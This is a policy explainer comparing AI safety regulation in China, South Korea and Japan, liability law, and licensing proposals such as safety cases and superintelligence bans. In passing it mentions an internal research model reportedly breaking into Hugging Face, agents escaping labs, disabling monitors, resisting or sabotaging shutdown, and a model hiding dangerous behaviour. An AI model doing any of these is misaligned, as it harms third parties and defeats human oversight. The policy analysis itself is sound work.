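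The security standard began as a technical document in 2024 and lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. With 300 questions in each sample, it could wrongly answer up to 15 and wrongly refuse up to 15. The list includes no separate measure of how well the model can hack or design a weapon.

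China's labelling rules require AI-generated content to carry a notice that users can see or hear, and a record in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check the metadata and warn viewers, so a label can protect both the person shown in a faked video and voters who might believe it.

The new article in China's Cybersecurity Law mostly commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring. It sets no standard for developers to meet. The law's maximum fine for network security failures is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

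The rules on human-like services focus most on individual users. The CAC's December 2025 draft required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. It also required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users.

### What binds Chinese developers on weapons and loss of control

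China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. But the framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

The binding rules deal with these dangers only indirectly. Chatbot instructions for making a nerve agent would probably violate the ban on content that endangers national security, and ordinary criminal law covers anyone who used them. The closest binding rule on loss of control may be a 2023 rule on research ethics. It requires outside experts to review research on highly autonomous decision-making systems meant for situations that put safety or health at risk.

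No binding Chinese rule appears to require developers to measure a frontier model's weapons knowledge or to withhold a model that exceeds a set level of danger. The Interim Measures also exclude models not offered to the public. If an experimental agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into another computer system, the Cybersecurity Law might apply to the break-in, but the filing rules would not have helped prevent it.

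Some Chinese researchers want to go further. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a mainly Chinese group wrote with contributions from people at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut systems down. This scholarly report does not represent the government's position.

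The best argument for China's approach is that officials can act on both systemic and individual harm without waiting for a court. If a model helped criminals attack hospitals, officials could order the developer to block the criminals' accounts and order platforms to remove the malicious code on the same day. They can also write a narrow rule for a new type of product, as they did for AI companions, instead of amending one large statute.

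The main weakness of China's system is that the same people decide whether an answer is dangerous and whether it is politically acceptable. If a user asks about a chemical leak that local officials have hidden, a company worried about its filing has good reason to make the model refuse, even though the refusal could leave people near the leak in danger. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals helps only if the testers think the model should answer that question. Independent courts and journalists could correct such a decision elsewhere, but they have little power to do so in China.

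### South Korea's two sets of duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, making the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI regime, according to Yoo (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act.

Article 32 concerns the largest systems. As 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains, a system must meet three conditions to fall under it:

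- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs the system. It must also monitor for accidents, prepare to respond to them, and submit the results of this work to the science minister. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act's provisions refer to risk in general and to areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability. The Act does not name weapons or loss of control. A developer would have to consider an attack on hospitals, but would have more freedom to decide how seriously to take a model that resists shutdown.

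Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, whatever its size. Before launch, a company must check whether its product qualifies. It first considers whether the AI is used in one of ten areas, which include health care, drinking water, hiring and lending, and then how much the AI affects the outcome. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* gives an example from hiring, where software that corrects spelling in job applications only assists the employer, while software that ranks the applicants may effectively decide who gets rejected. An employer can't easily avoid the duties by having a manager approve the ranking without reading it.

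The operator of a high-impact system must have a risk management plan, safeguards for users, and a way to explain the main criteria behind a result, and must publish contact details for the person supervising the system. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that both sets of duties can apply to one system. An example might be a frontier model that screens loan applications.

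This division fits the two kinds of harm fairly well. Article 32 addresses dangers that could affect many people at once, and the high-impact rules help applicants rejected by a machine. Neither covers the falsely accused man, because a chatbot answering a neighbour's question is outside the ten areas to which the high-impact rules apply.

### Small fines and a long grace period

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) for each violation, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum is $300 million, about 15,000 times as much.

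The ministry also can't fine a developer directly for skipping a risk assessment. It must first order the developer to comply, and can impose a fine if the developer ignores the order. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists failing to appoint a domestic representative as another ground for a fine. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint one if they are large enough, for instance if they average at least a million Korean users a day. This gives the ministry someone in Korea to deal with.

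For at least the first year, the ministry is generally deferring fines and investigations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. AlgeriaTech describes the grace period as suspending only fines. The ministry does keep its legal power to investigate, but it has said it will seldom do so. The duties already apply, as 정 emphasises.

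The exception fits Article 32 badly because a developer is supposed to assess a model before anyone gets hurt, but during the grace period the ministry may not check whether it did until patients have died. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the ministry describing its aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

Defenders of this restraint can point to South Korea's position in the AI race. In The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026), Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon argues that a leading country can adjust its pace more easily than one that is still catching up. He also wants safety work to keep pace with the technology. The Act lets companies practise managing risk before mistakes have serious consequences, and some seem to be doing so. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *AI기본법 후속 법령 시행…생성성 AI 표시 의무 본격 시행* reports that Naver, Kakao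 and other large firms have been setting up AI safety teams and risk management systems.

Companies also needed time to understand the law. The law's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

The Act's main weakness is its $20,000 maximum fine, which a large developer would hardly notice. A lack of clarity doesn't justify such a low maximum, and it will remain after the grace period ends. The ministry also promotes the industry it regulates, which may make it reluctant to suspend a popular service.

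Some legislators think the safety rules themselves are too limited. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit an AI agent's permissions in advance.

### Guidance and publicity in Japan

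Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act sets up an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to write guidelines. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act provides no penalty for those that don't.

When someone's improper use or development of AI violates people's rights or interests, Japan's government can study the case and give the companies involved guidance or advice. It can also inform the public, and officials have suggested that this could include naming a company responsible for serious abuse. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make non-consensual images, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards.

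Such requests may carry more weight in Japan than a foreign lawyer would expect. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The government also has influence as a customer. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete detailed check sheets, with verification before release and after major model updates. Companies that want government contracts have a strong reason to comply, and officials can revise a check sheet much faster than parliament can amend a statute.

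The main weakness of this approach is that it works best on companies that need the Japanese government's goodwill. For example, after an attack on Japanese hospitals, officials could ask an American developer what tests it had run, but a developer that sold little to the Japanese state could decline and accept some bad publicity. Publicity also does little to prevent harm, because the public usually has nothing to be angry about until a model has caused some.

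### How common binding duties are in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues count Japan among the seven jurisdictions in their study with no binding law on general-purpose AI. The study included only instruments that define general-purpose AI or a type of it, or that address risks specific to it. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, but it presumably does neither.

The researchers chose places with no frontier developer, aiming for a spread of regions and considering which languages the team could read. They searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and found 101 that qualified. They coded every section about systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, noting who had the duty, when it applied and whether it was binding. A provision counted as systemic risk assessment only if it addressed very serious harm beyond individual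 cases. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing.

They counted 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22%, were binding. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the binding ones. For systemic risk assessment the results were:

| Finding | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| At least one provision on systemic risk assessment | 16 of 20 |
| At least one such provision in binding law | 4 (Australia, Brazil, the EU, South Korea) |
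| A binding duty that reaches model developers across the economy | 2 (the EU, South Korea) |

Brazil's binding provisions cover AI in its courts and synthetic material in election campaigns, while Australia's binding provision applies to suppliers of online services. Nearly half of the provisions on systemic risk assessment place the duty on a public authority instead of a company. Fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority. In most of these places, a developer that concluded its model would help attack a hospital would not have to disclose that conclusion.

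The counts are a poor measure of how strict each law is. South Korea has five binding provisions on systemic risk assessment and the EU only one, because the researchers generally made one record for each section of a law, but the EU's provision carries far larger fines. The paper is also inconsistent about evaluation. According to the abstract, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but a later passage adds Article 30 of the Korean Act. Under that article, companies should try to get high-impact AI certified, which is hardly a firm duty, so the abstract is probably more accurate.

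Nobody on the team was fluent in Korean, so they relied on AI translation and an outside expert's checks. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. They recorded what laws require but didn't observe whether companies comply. The sample wasn't random, so 16 out of 20 is not an estimate for the whole world.

The World Internet Conference reached a similar result using a different method. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation, verification and accountability.

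Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that countries without a frontier developer can do little to constrain the leading laboratories and should regulate how people use AI instead. Most of the twenty jurisdictions have in effect done this. South Korea is the main test of his view outside the EU because it has imposed duties on developers, almost all of which are foreign. It is not yet clear whether they would obey an order from the South Korean government.

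## The case for liability and existing law first

Supporters of liability think that even countries with frontier developers should start by regulating how people use AI, rather than the models themselves. They want the law to apply when someone uses AI harmfully, and to make whoever could have prevented the damage pay for it. A court can decide such a claim without a compute threshold or a definition of systemic risk.

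Existing law already covers some of the harm AI causes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) includes among the laws that can apply to an AI company negligence, product liability, privacy law and consumer protection law such as section 5 of the FTC Act. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer its chatbot had given a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes.

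### Why start from harm

Some supporters care most about people AI products have already hurt. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* backs a federal liability bill by pointing to parents whose children died after chatbots manipulated and abused them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, says he doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He wants Congress to hold companies accountable for damage "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A family can prove a past injury without having to show what AI will do in the future, though the harms that are easiest to prove aren't necessarily the largest.

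In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a similar policy on the grounds that AI will change society over decades, which would give ordinary institutions time to adapt. They expect slow change because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before it has much effect, as factories did with electricity. They also doubt that a developer can make a model safe by working on the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, while the company that runs the recipient's inbox can check the sender and the links.

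The Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026 is a problem for the part of this argument that relies on slow adoption. OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to a research model that it used only internally, so the harm came before any customer had adopted the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger for effects on jobs or schools, which depend on how fast people adopt the technology.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, takes catastrophe much more seriously and thinks tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, can help prevent it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with three other researchers who see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators take over. He argues that a developer collects the profits from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk. If the developer had to pay for all the expected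 harm, it would look for any safeguard worth its cost, including ones no regulator had thought of.

### What a claimant has to prove

In an American negligence claim, the injured person generally has to prove four things:

- the defendant owed them a duty of care;
- the defendant breached it by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been;
- the breach caused the injury;
- the injury is of a kind the law compensates.

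Judges sometimes explain the second element with a comparison of costs. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < Δ*p* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*p* the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* the loss. Suppose monitoring for $2 million would cut the chance of a $500 million hospital attack from 3% to 1%. The expected loss falls by $10 million, so a developer that saved the $2 million looks negligent.

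Such figures are rarely available in real cases, and AI companies have few established safety practices that a court could use instead. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo says that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. The disclosure laws may help, because a claimant can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework.

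In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in how the company made the product, how it designed it, or what it failed to warn about. For design defects, many American states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to a negligence test.

Nobody can fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer, but a claimant may not need to. Anat Lior, another law professor, gives Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the incident without examining the car's data.

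### The chatbot suits

The best-known ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit a mother filed in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let several claims proceed, including some for product liability. Jones Walker explains that the surviving claims rested on allegations about the product's design, its human-like features and whether the defendants could have foreseen the harm.

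At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

Causation is probably the hardest element in these cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide say that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI has answered that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than a hundred times to seek help. The parents can reply that a safer design would have ended those conversations, but their case then depends partly on whether ending them would have saved his life.

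By August 2026, OpenAI was facing a dozen lawsuits, according to Axios, over deaths, mental distress and what the plaintiffs call a dangerous public nuisance. AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy say in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) that lawyers generally agree the law doesn't cover text a company's own model generates.

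The man whom a chatbot falsely accused of murder could sue for defamation, but an earlier case suggests he would struggle to win. In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after a radio host sued over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and the host couldn't prove negligence or damage.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

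The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so a European claimant will often not have to prove carelessness. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider how people can be expected to use it. For a chatbot popular with teenagers, expected use would presumably include long late-night conversations with users in distress.

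The Directive makes such a case easier to prove. Suppose parents present a plausible claim and ask for records of how often the chatbot discussed suicide methods during testing. The court can order the company to disclose them, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely.

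The Directive compensates people, not companies, and covers only some losses:

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's death or injury in the hospital attack | Yes, if a defect in the model caused it |
| The hospital company's lost income | No |
| A teenager's medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Damage to the reputation of the falsely accused man | No |

A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. Frontier developers would probably use it often, since researchers keep finding behaviour that earlier tests missed. The Directive also covers only products on the market, so people harmed by an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory cannot claim under it, though negligence law is not limited to marketed products.

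The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people who have to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for damage to reputation or discrimination therefore still fall under older national laws.

### When an agent breaks in

Hacking laws fit AI agents badly because they were written for people who mean to break in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. Even its provision on recklessness requires intentional access (Ballard Spahr, 2026). No court had decided how to measure intent when an agent breaks in by itself.

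In a related case, an appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had broken this law by covertly entering private customer accounts. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling may offer little guidance on agents that leave a laboratory without anyone's instruction.

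Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to fill this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a person or business that operates an agent would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop operators and developers.

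The most important words in the bill are "reason to know". After the Hugging Face attack, a leading laboratory could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect its agents to hack. The parties would instead argue in court about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which would bring hacking law closer to negligence.

Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, published six days later, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This matters because the victims of a runaway agent have usually never been the developer's customers.

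Two proposals cover more than hacking. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups and attorneys general sue over defective designs and missing warnings (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would also cover reputational injury (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026), so it might help the falsely accused man more than any of the other proposals.

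Companies are trying to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act would prohibit developers from making customers waive their rights. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the Act could also make a customer that runs an AI product liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Victims would be more likely to be compensated, but a clinic that bought a scheduling agent could owe damages for a fault it had no way to find.

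An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead have limited developers' liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Such a limit would weaken deterrence of the harms that most worry Weil.

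Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in AI legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government. A new right to sue also has no effect if victims don't use it. Hugging Face could have brought the obvious test case, but its chief executive said he had no plans to sue.

### A disaster larger than the company

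Even a claimant who wins can collect only what the defendant has. Suppose a firm with $20 billion in assets is about to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard costing $100 million would halve that chance.

For society, the expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so halving it is worth $500 million. That is five times the cost of the safeguard. But the firm can lose no more than its $20 billion. Its own expected loss is

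0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million,

and the safeguard saves it $10 million. A firm that cares only about money will refuse to spend $100 million to save $10 million, even if it knows that it would lose every lawsuit.

The same firm has good incentives to prevent smaller disasters. If the worst outcome were a $2 billion attack on hospitals, it could pay in full, so each dollar of expected harm it prevented would save it a dollar. A larger firm would also be more careful, since at these odds the safeguard pays for itself once the owners have $200 billion to lose. Owners can lose the value of the business as well as its cash, so a highly valued laboratory has more reason for care than its cash alone would give it. But it still has too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would be several times its value.

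### Punitive damages, insurance and strict liability

Weil's main answer, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to make the firm pay earlier, while it still can. The paper proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe.

In the example, $980 million of the expected loss falls on other people. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, in which agents shut down one clinic and do $5 million of damage. If a court then awarded $9.8 billion in punitive damages, the firm's expected punitive payment would be $980 million, equal to the expected loss that falls on others. A safeguard that halved both risks would now save the firm about $500 million in expected costs, so the firm would be willing to pay $100 million for it.

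The proposal works only if near misses are fairly likely, which with these figures means a chance of at least about 5%. If the chance were 1%, the award would have to be $98 billion, which the firm couldn't pay either. Weil accepts that the damages he proposes can't deter disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by near misses. One example might be a disaster caused by a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

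A firm could also prevent the small harms that lead to punitive damages without reducing the risk of catastrophe. It might save up to $980 million in expected punitive damages by spending $50 million on software that stops agents from entering clinics, while leaving the trillion-dollar risk untouched. Weil conceded this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the award to depend heavily on how far measures that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. That is sensible, but the court would have to estimate this as well as the probability and cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance is 0.01%, the right award is about a tenth as large.

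American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the victim's loss will be constitutional. An award of $9.8 billion for $5 million of damage is 1,960 times the loss.

Compulsory insurance would also put an insurer's money at stake. If the firm had to carry $200 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $200 million. The safeguard would halve the premium, saving the firm $100 million on top of the $10 million it would save on its own assets. The firm would then buy the safeguard, provided the insurer could see that it worked. With only $100 billion of cover, the total saving would be $60 million, and the firm would not buy it.

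Insurers seem unlikely to offer one company $200 billion of cover for a risk with no history of claims. Even how to price much smaller risks from agents is still unsettled, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Somebody would therefore have to test models before any harm occurred, which other supporters of liability hoped to avoid.

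Strict liability means that a firm pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. Victims would no longer have to show which safety tests a reasonable laboratory would have run. The firm would also have a reason to find precautions that courts wouldn't have known to demand. But Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, so legislators would probably have to do it. Strict liability also doesn't solve the problem of insolvency, because the firm in the example already expects to pay everything it has.

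Liability also cannot easily address the effects of competition. If one laboratory releases a stronger model and its rivals cut their testing to catch up, a court could hold each rival responsible for its own accidents. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, says it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first laboratory pay for those accidents.

### Harm without a claimant

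All these remedies depend on somebody suing, and often nobody will. Smuha (2021) explains why in *Beyond the individual* by separating three kinds of harm. If police use a biased face recognition system and arrest the wrong man, he suffers an individual harm. The system's errors against everyone with his skin colour add up to a collective harm. There is also a societal harm, because even people who never encounter the system lose a society that treats its citizens equally.

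Legal remedies mostly belong to the people directly affected, and Smuha gives three reasons why they may not use them:

- They may not know that an AI system harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. A rejected job applicant rarely sees how the software ranked the others.
- The harm may be too small to justify a lawsuit. If a million people each lose $20, the total is $20 million, but no one will hire a lawyer for $20.
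- They may have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, such as a free service, even though it also affects people who never agreed.

Class actions help with the second problem by combining small claims, but they don't create a claim for harm to the public as a whole. Suppose several companies' models flood a local election with plausible falsehoods, and voters stop believing even accurate reports. A voter who read none of the falsehoods still has a worse election, but she has no injury a court would recognise. The effect builds up over months from the actions of many developers, campaigns and platforms, and perhaps none of them did enough to count as its cause.

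Some large effects don't involve a legal wrong. A translator who loses her work to a cheaper AI service generally can't sue its maker, because the law permits competition. *Collective Societal Risks*, from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, similarly says that EU rules miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

Public officials can fill part of the gap by suing on the public's behalf, as California did with its nuisance claim against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to Dickinson Wright. If he wins, a judge will set conditions for models before release, with less technical help than a regulator would have.

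Smuha looks to environmental law, which faced the same difficulty with pollution. She proposes public assessments of an AI system's effects on society before anyone uses it, an agency to monitor those effects, and a right for any member of the public to challenge certain decisions without proving a personal injury. She admits that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. The right she proposes is also aimed mainly at decisions by public authorities, so a citizen could more easily challenge a court's use of sentencing software than a company's release of a chatbot.

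## The case for permission before development

Damages and fines come after the harm, and courts cannot undo some harms, such as the deaths of patients in the hospital attack or the spread of a virus between people. Supporters of prior permission conclude that the developer of a very dangerous system should have to show that it is safe before releasing or even training it.

The argument for requiring permission before development depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a year of extra testing would delay $30 billion of benefits. If officials could withdraw a dangerous model after $1 billion of damage, the expected loss from releasing it now is $20 million, so the testing isn't worth the delay. If the damage would be permanent and cost $5 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion, and testing is worthwhile if it would catch a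 dangerous model at least 30% of the time.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer runs two tests of whether a new model could help an amateur make a virus, and the results conflict. Under a disclosure law like California's, the developer can publish both results and sell the model. Under liability law, it can also sell the model, and the victims of an attack would have to prove later that the model's help mattered. Under a permission rule, the developer can't sell the model yet, because the uncertainty counts against the developer.

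The EU puts part of this burden on developers, but they can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to accept their reasoning.

A permission rule makes wrongful rejections more common. If officials reject a model that would have helped doctors diagnose cancer, some patients die who would have lived, and their families will probably never know that the model could have saved them.

### How regulators approve medicines and reactors

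American drug companies need permission at two stages. Before trying a new drug on people, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, along with a plan for the trial, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, comparing patients who get it with patients who don't. The FDA approves the drug for a particular use if the benefits outweigh the risks.

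Even these trials leave some uncertainty. If none of *n* patients suffers a certain side effect, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore can't rule out a rate just under one in 1,000, which would mean almost 1,000 cases among a million later patients.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also traditionally required two permissions, one to build a reactor and another to run it. The applicant has to show that the plant can withstand specified accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe. Engineers also combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate how often the core would be damaged. The commission's benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

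Both kinds of evidence are easier to get than evidence about a frontier model. Patients in a trial resemble the patients who will take the drug later, and pumps and valves have long records of use. But a model's behavior can change with the wording of a request, users keep finding new ways to use it, some of them deliberately harmful, and experts dispute how far tests can prove it safe. Testing can also endanger people who aren't involved in it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

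### What a safety case contains

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that safety cases should come before further frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

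For a training run, the main claim might be that the model's agents will not break into anyone else's computers. The developer could support it with two narrower claims, that the network blocks unapproved connections and that monitors will stop any agent that gets through. The developer would then need evidence for each, such as results from outside experts who tried to get past the block.

The structure helps a reviewer find the weak step. Suppose the block fails once in 100 attempts and the monitors miss one agent in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen together once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent that can get past the block may also be good at disabling monitors. If it disables them in half of the attempts that get past the block, both safeguards fail once in 200 attempts, 50 times as often as the developer's case suggested.

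Unlike a safety framework, a safety case requires the developer to argue for a conclusion about one model and one activity. Before training, the developer can't test the finished model, so the argument has to rely mostly on containment and on how smaller models behaved. Officials could approve the training run in stages, with tests at each stage before the developer adds more computing power.

Requiring a developer to make a case before starting a training run creates a licensing system only if someone else can reject the case and stop the run. If the developer judges its own case, the requirement is a demanding form of self-regulation.

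### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system.

The permanent ban would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". The sponsors' release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as an AI that either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

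The pause on other advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Companies that dislike the pause would have good reason to want the department set up quickly.

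Individuals who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business.

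Some people who build these systems support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted something "more measured".

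Legislators in Britain have a similar idea, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in both countries. The British sponsor, quoted by Pinsent Masons, argues that superintelligence would be a "rogue power" inside Britain's own data centres.

### Two narrower bills

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who supports the Sanders bill, also plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban AI capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the target as AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. A new agency would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Developers could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards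 or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system, which suggests that some form of licence would follow the ban. Khanna had not introduced the bill by mid-November, so its exact wording was not final.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful systems. It would not ban those systems or require a licence for them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order companies to use this ability after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials might first require it only to disable one capability.

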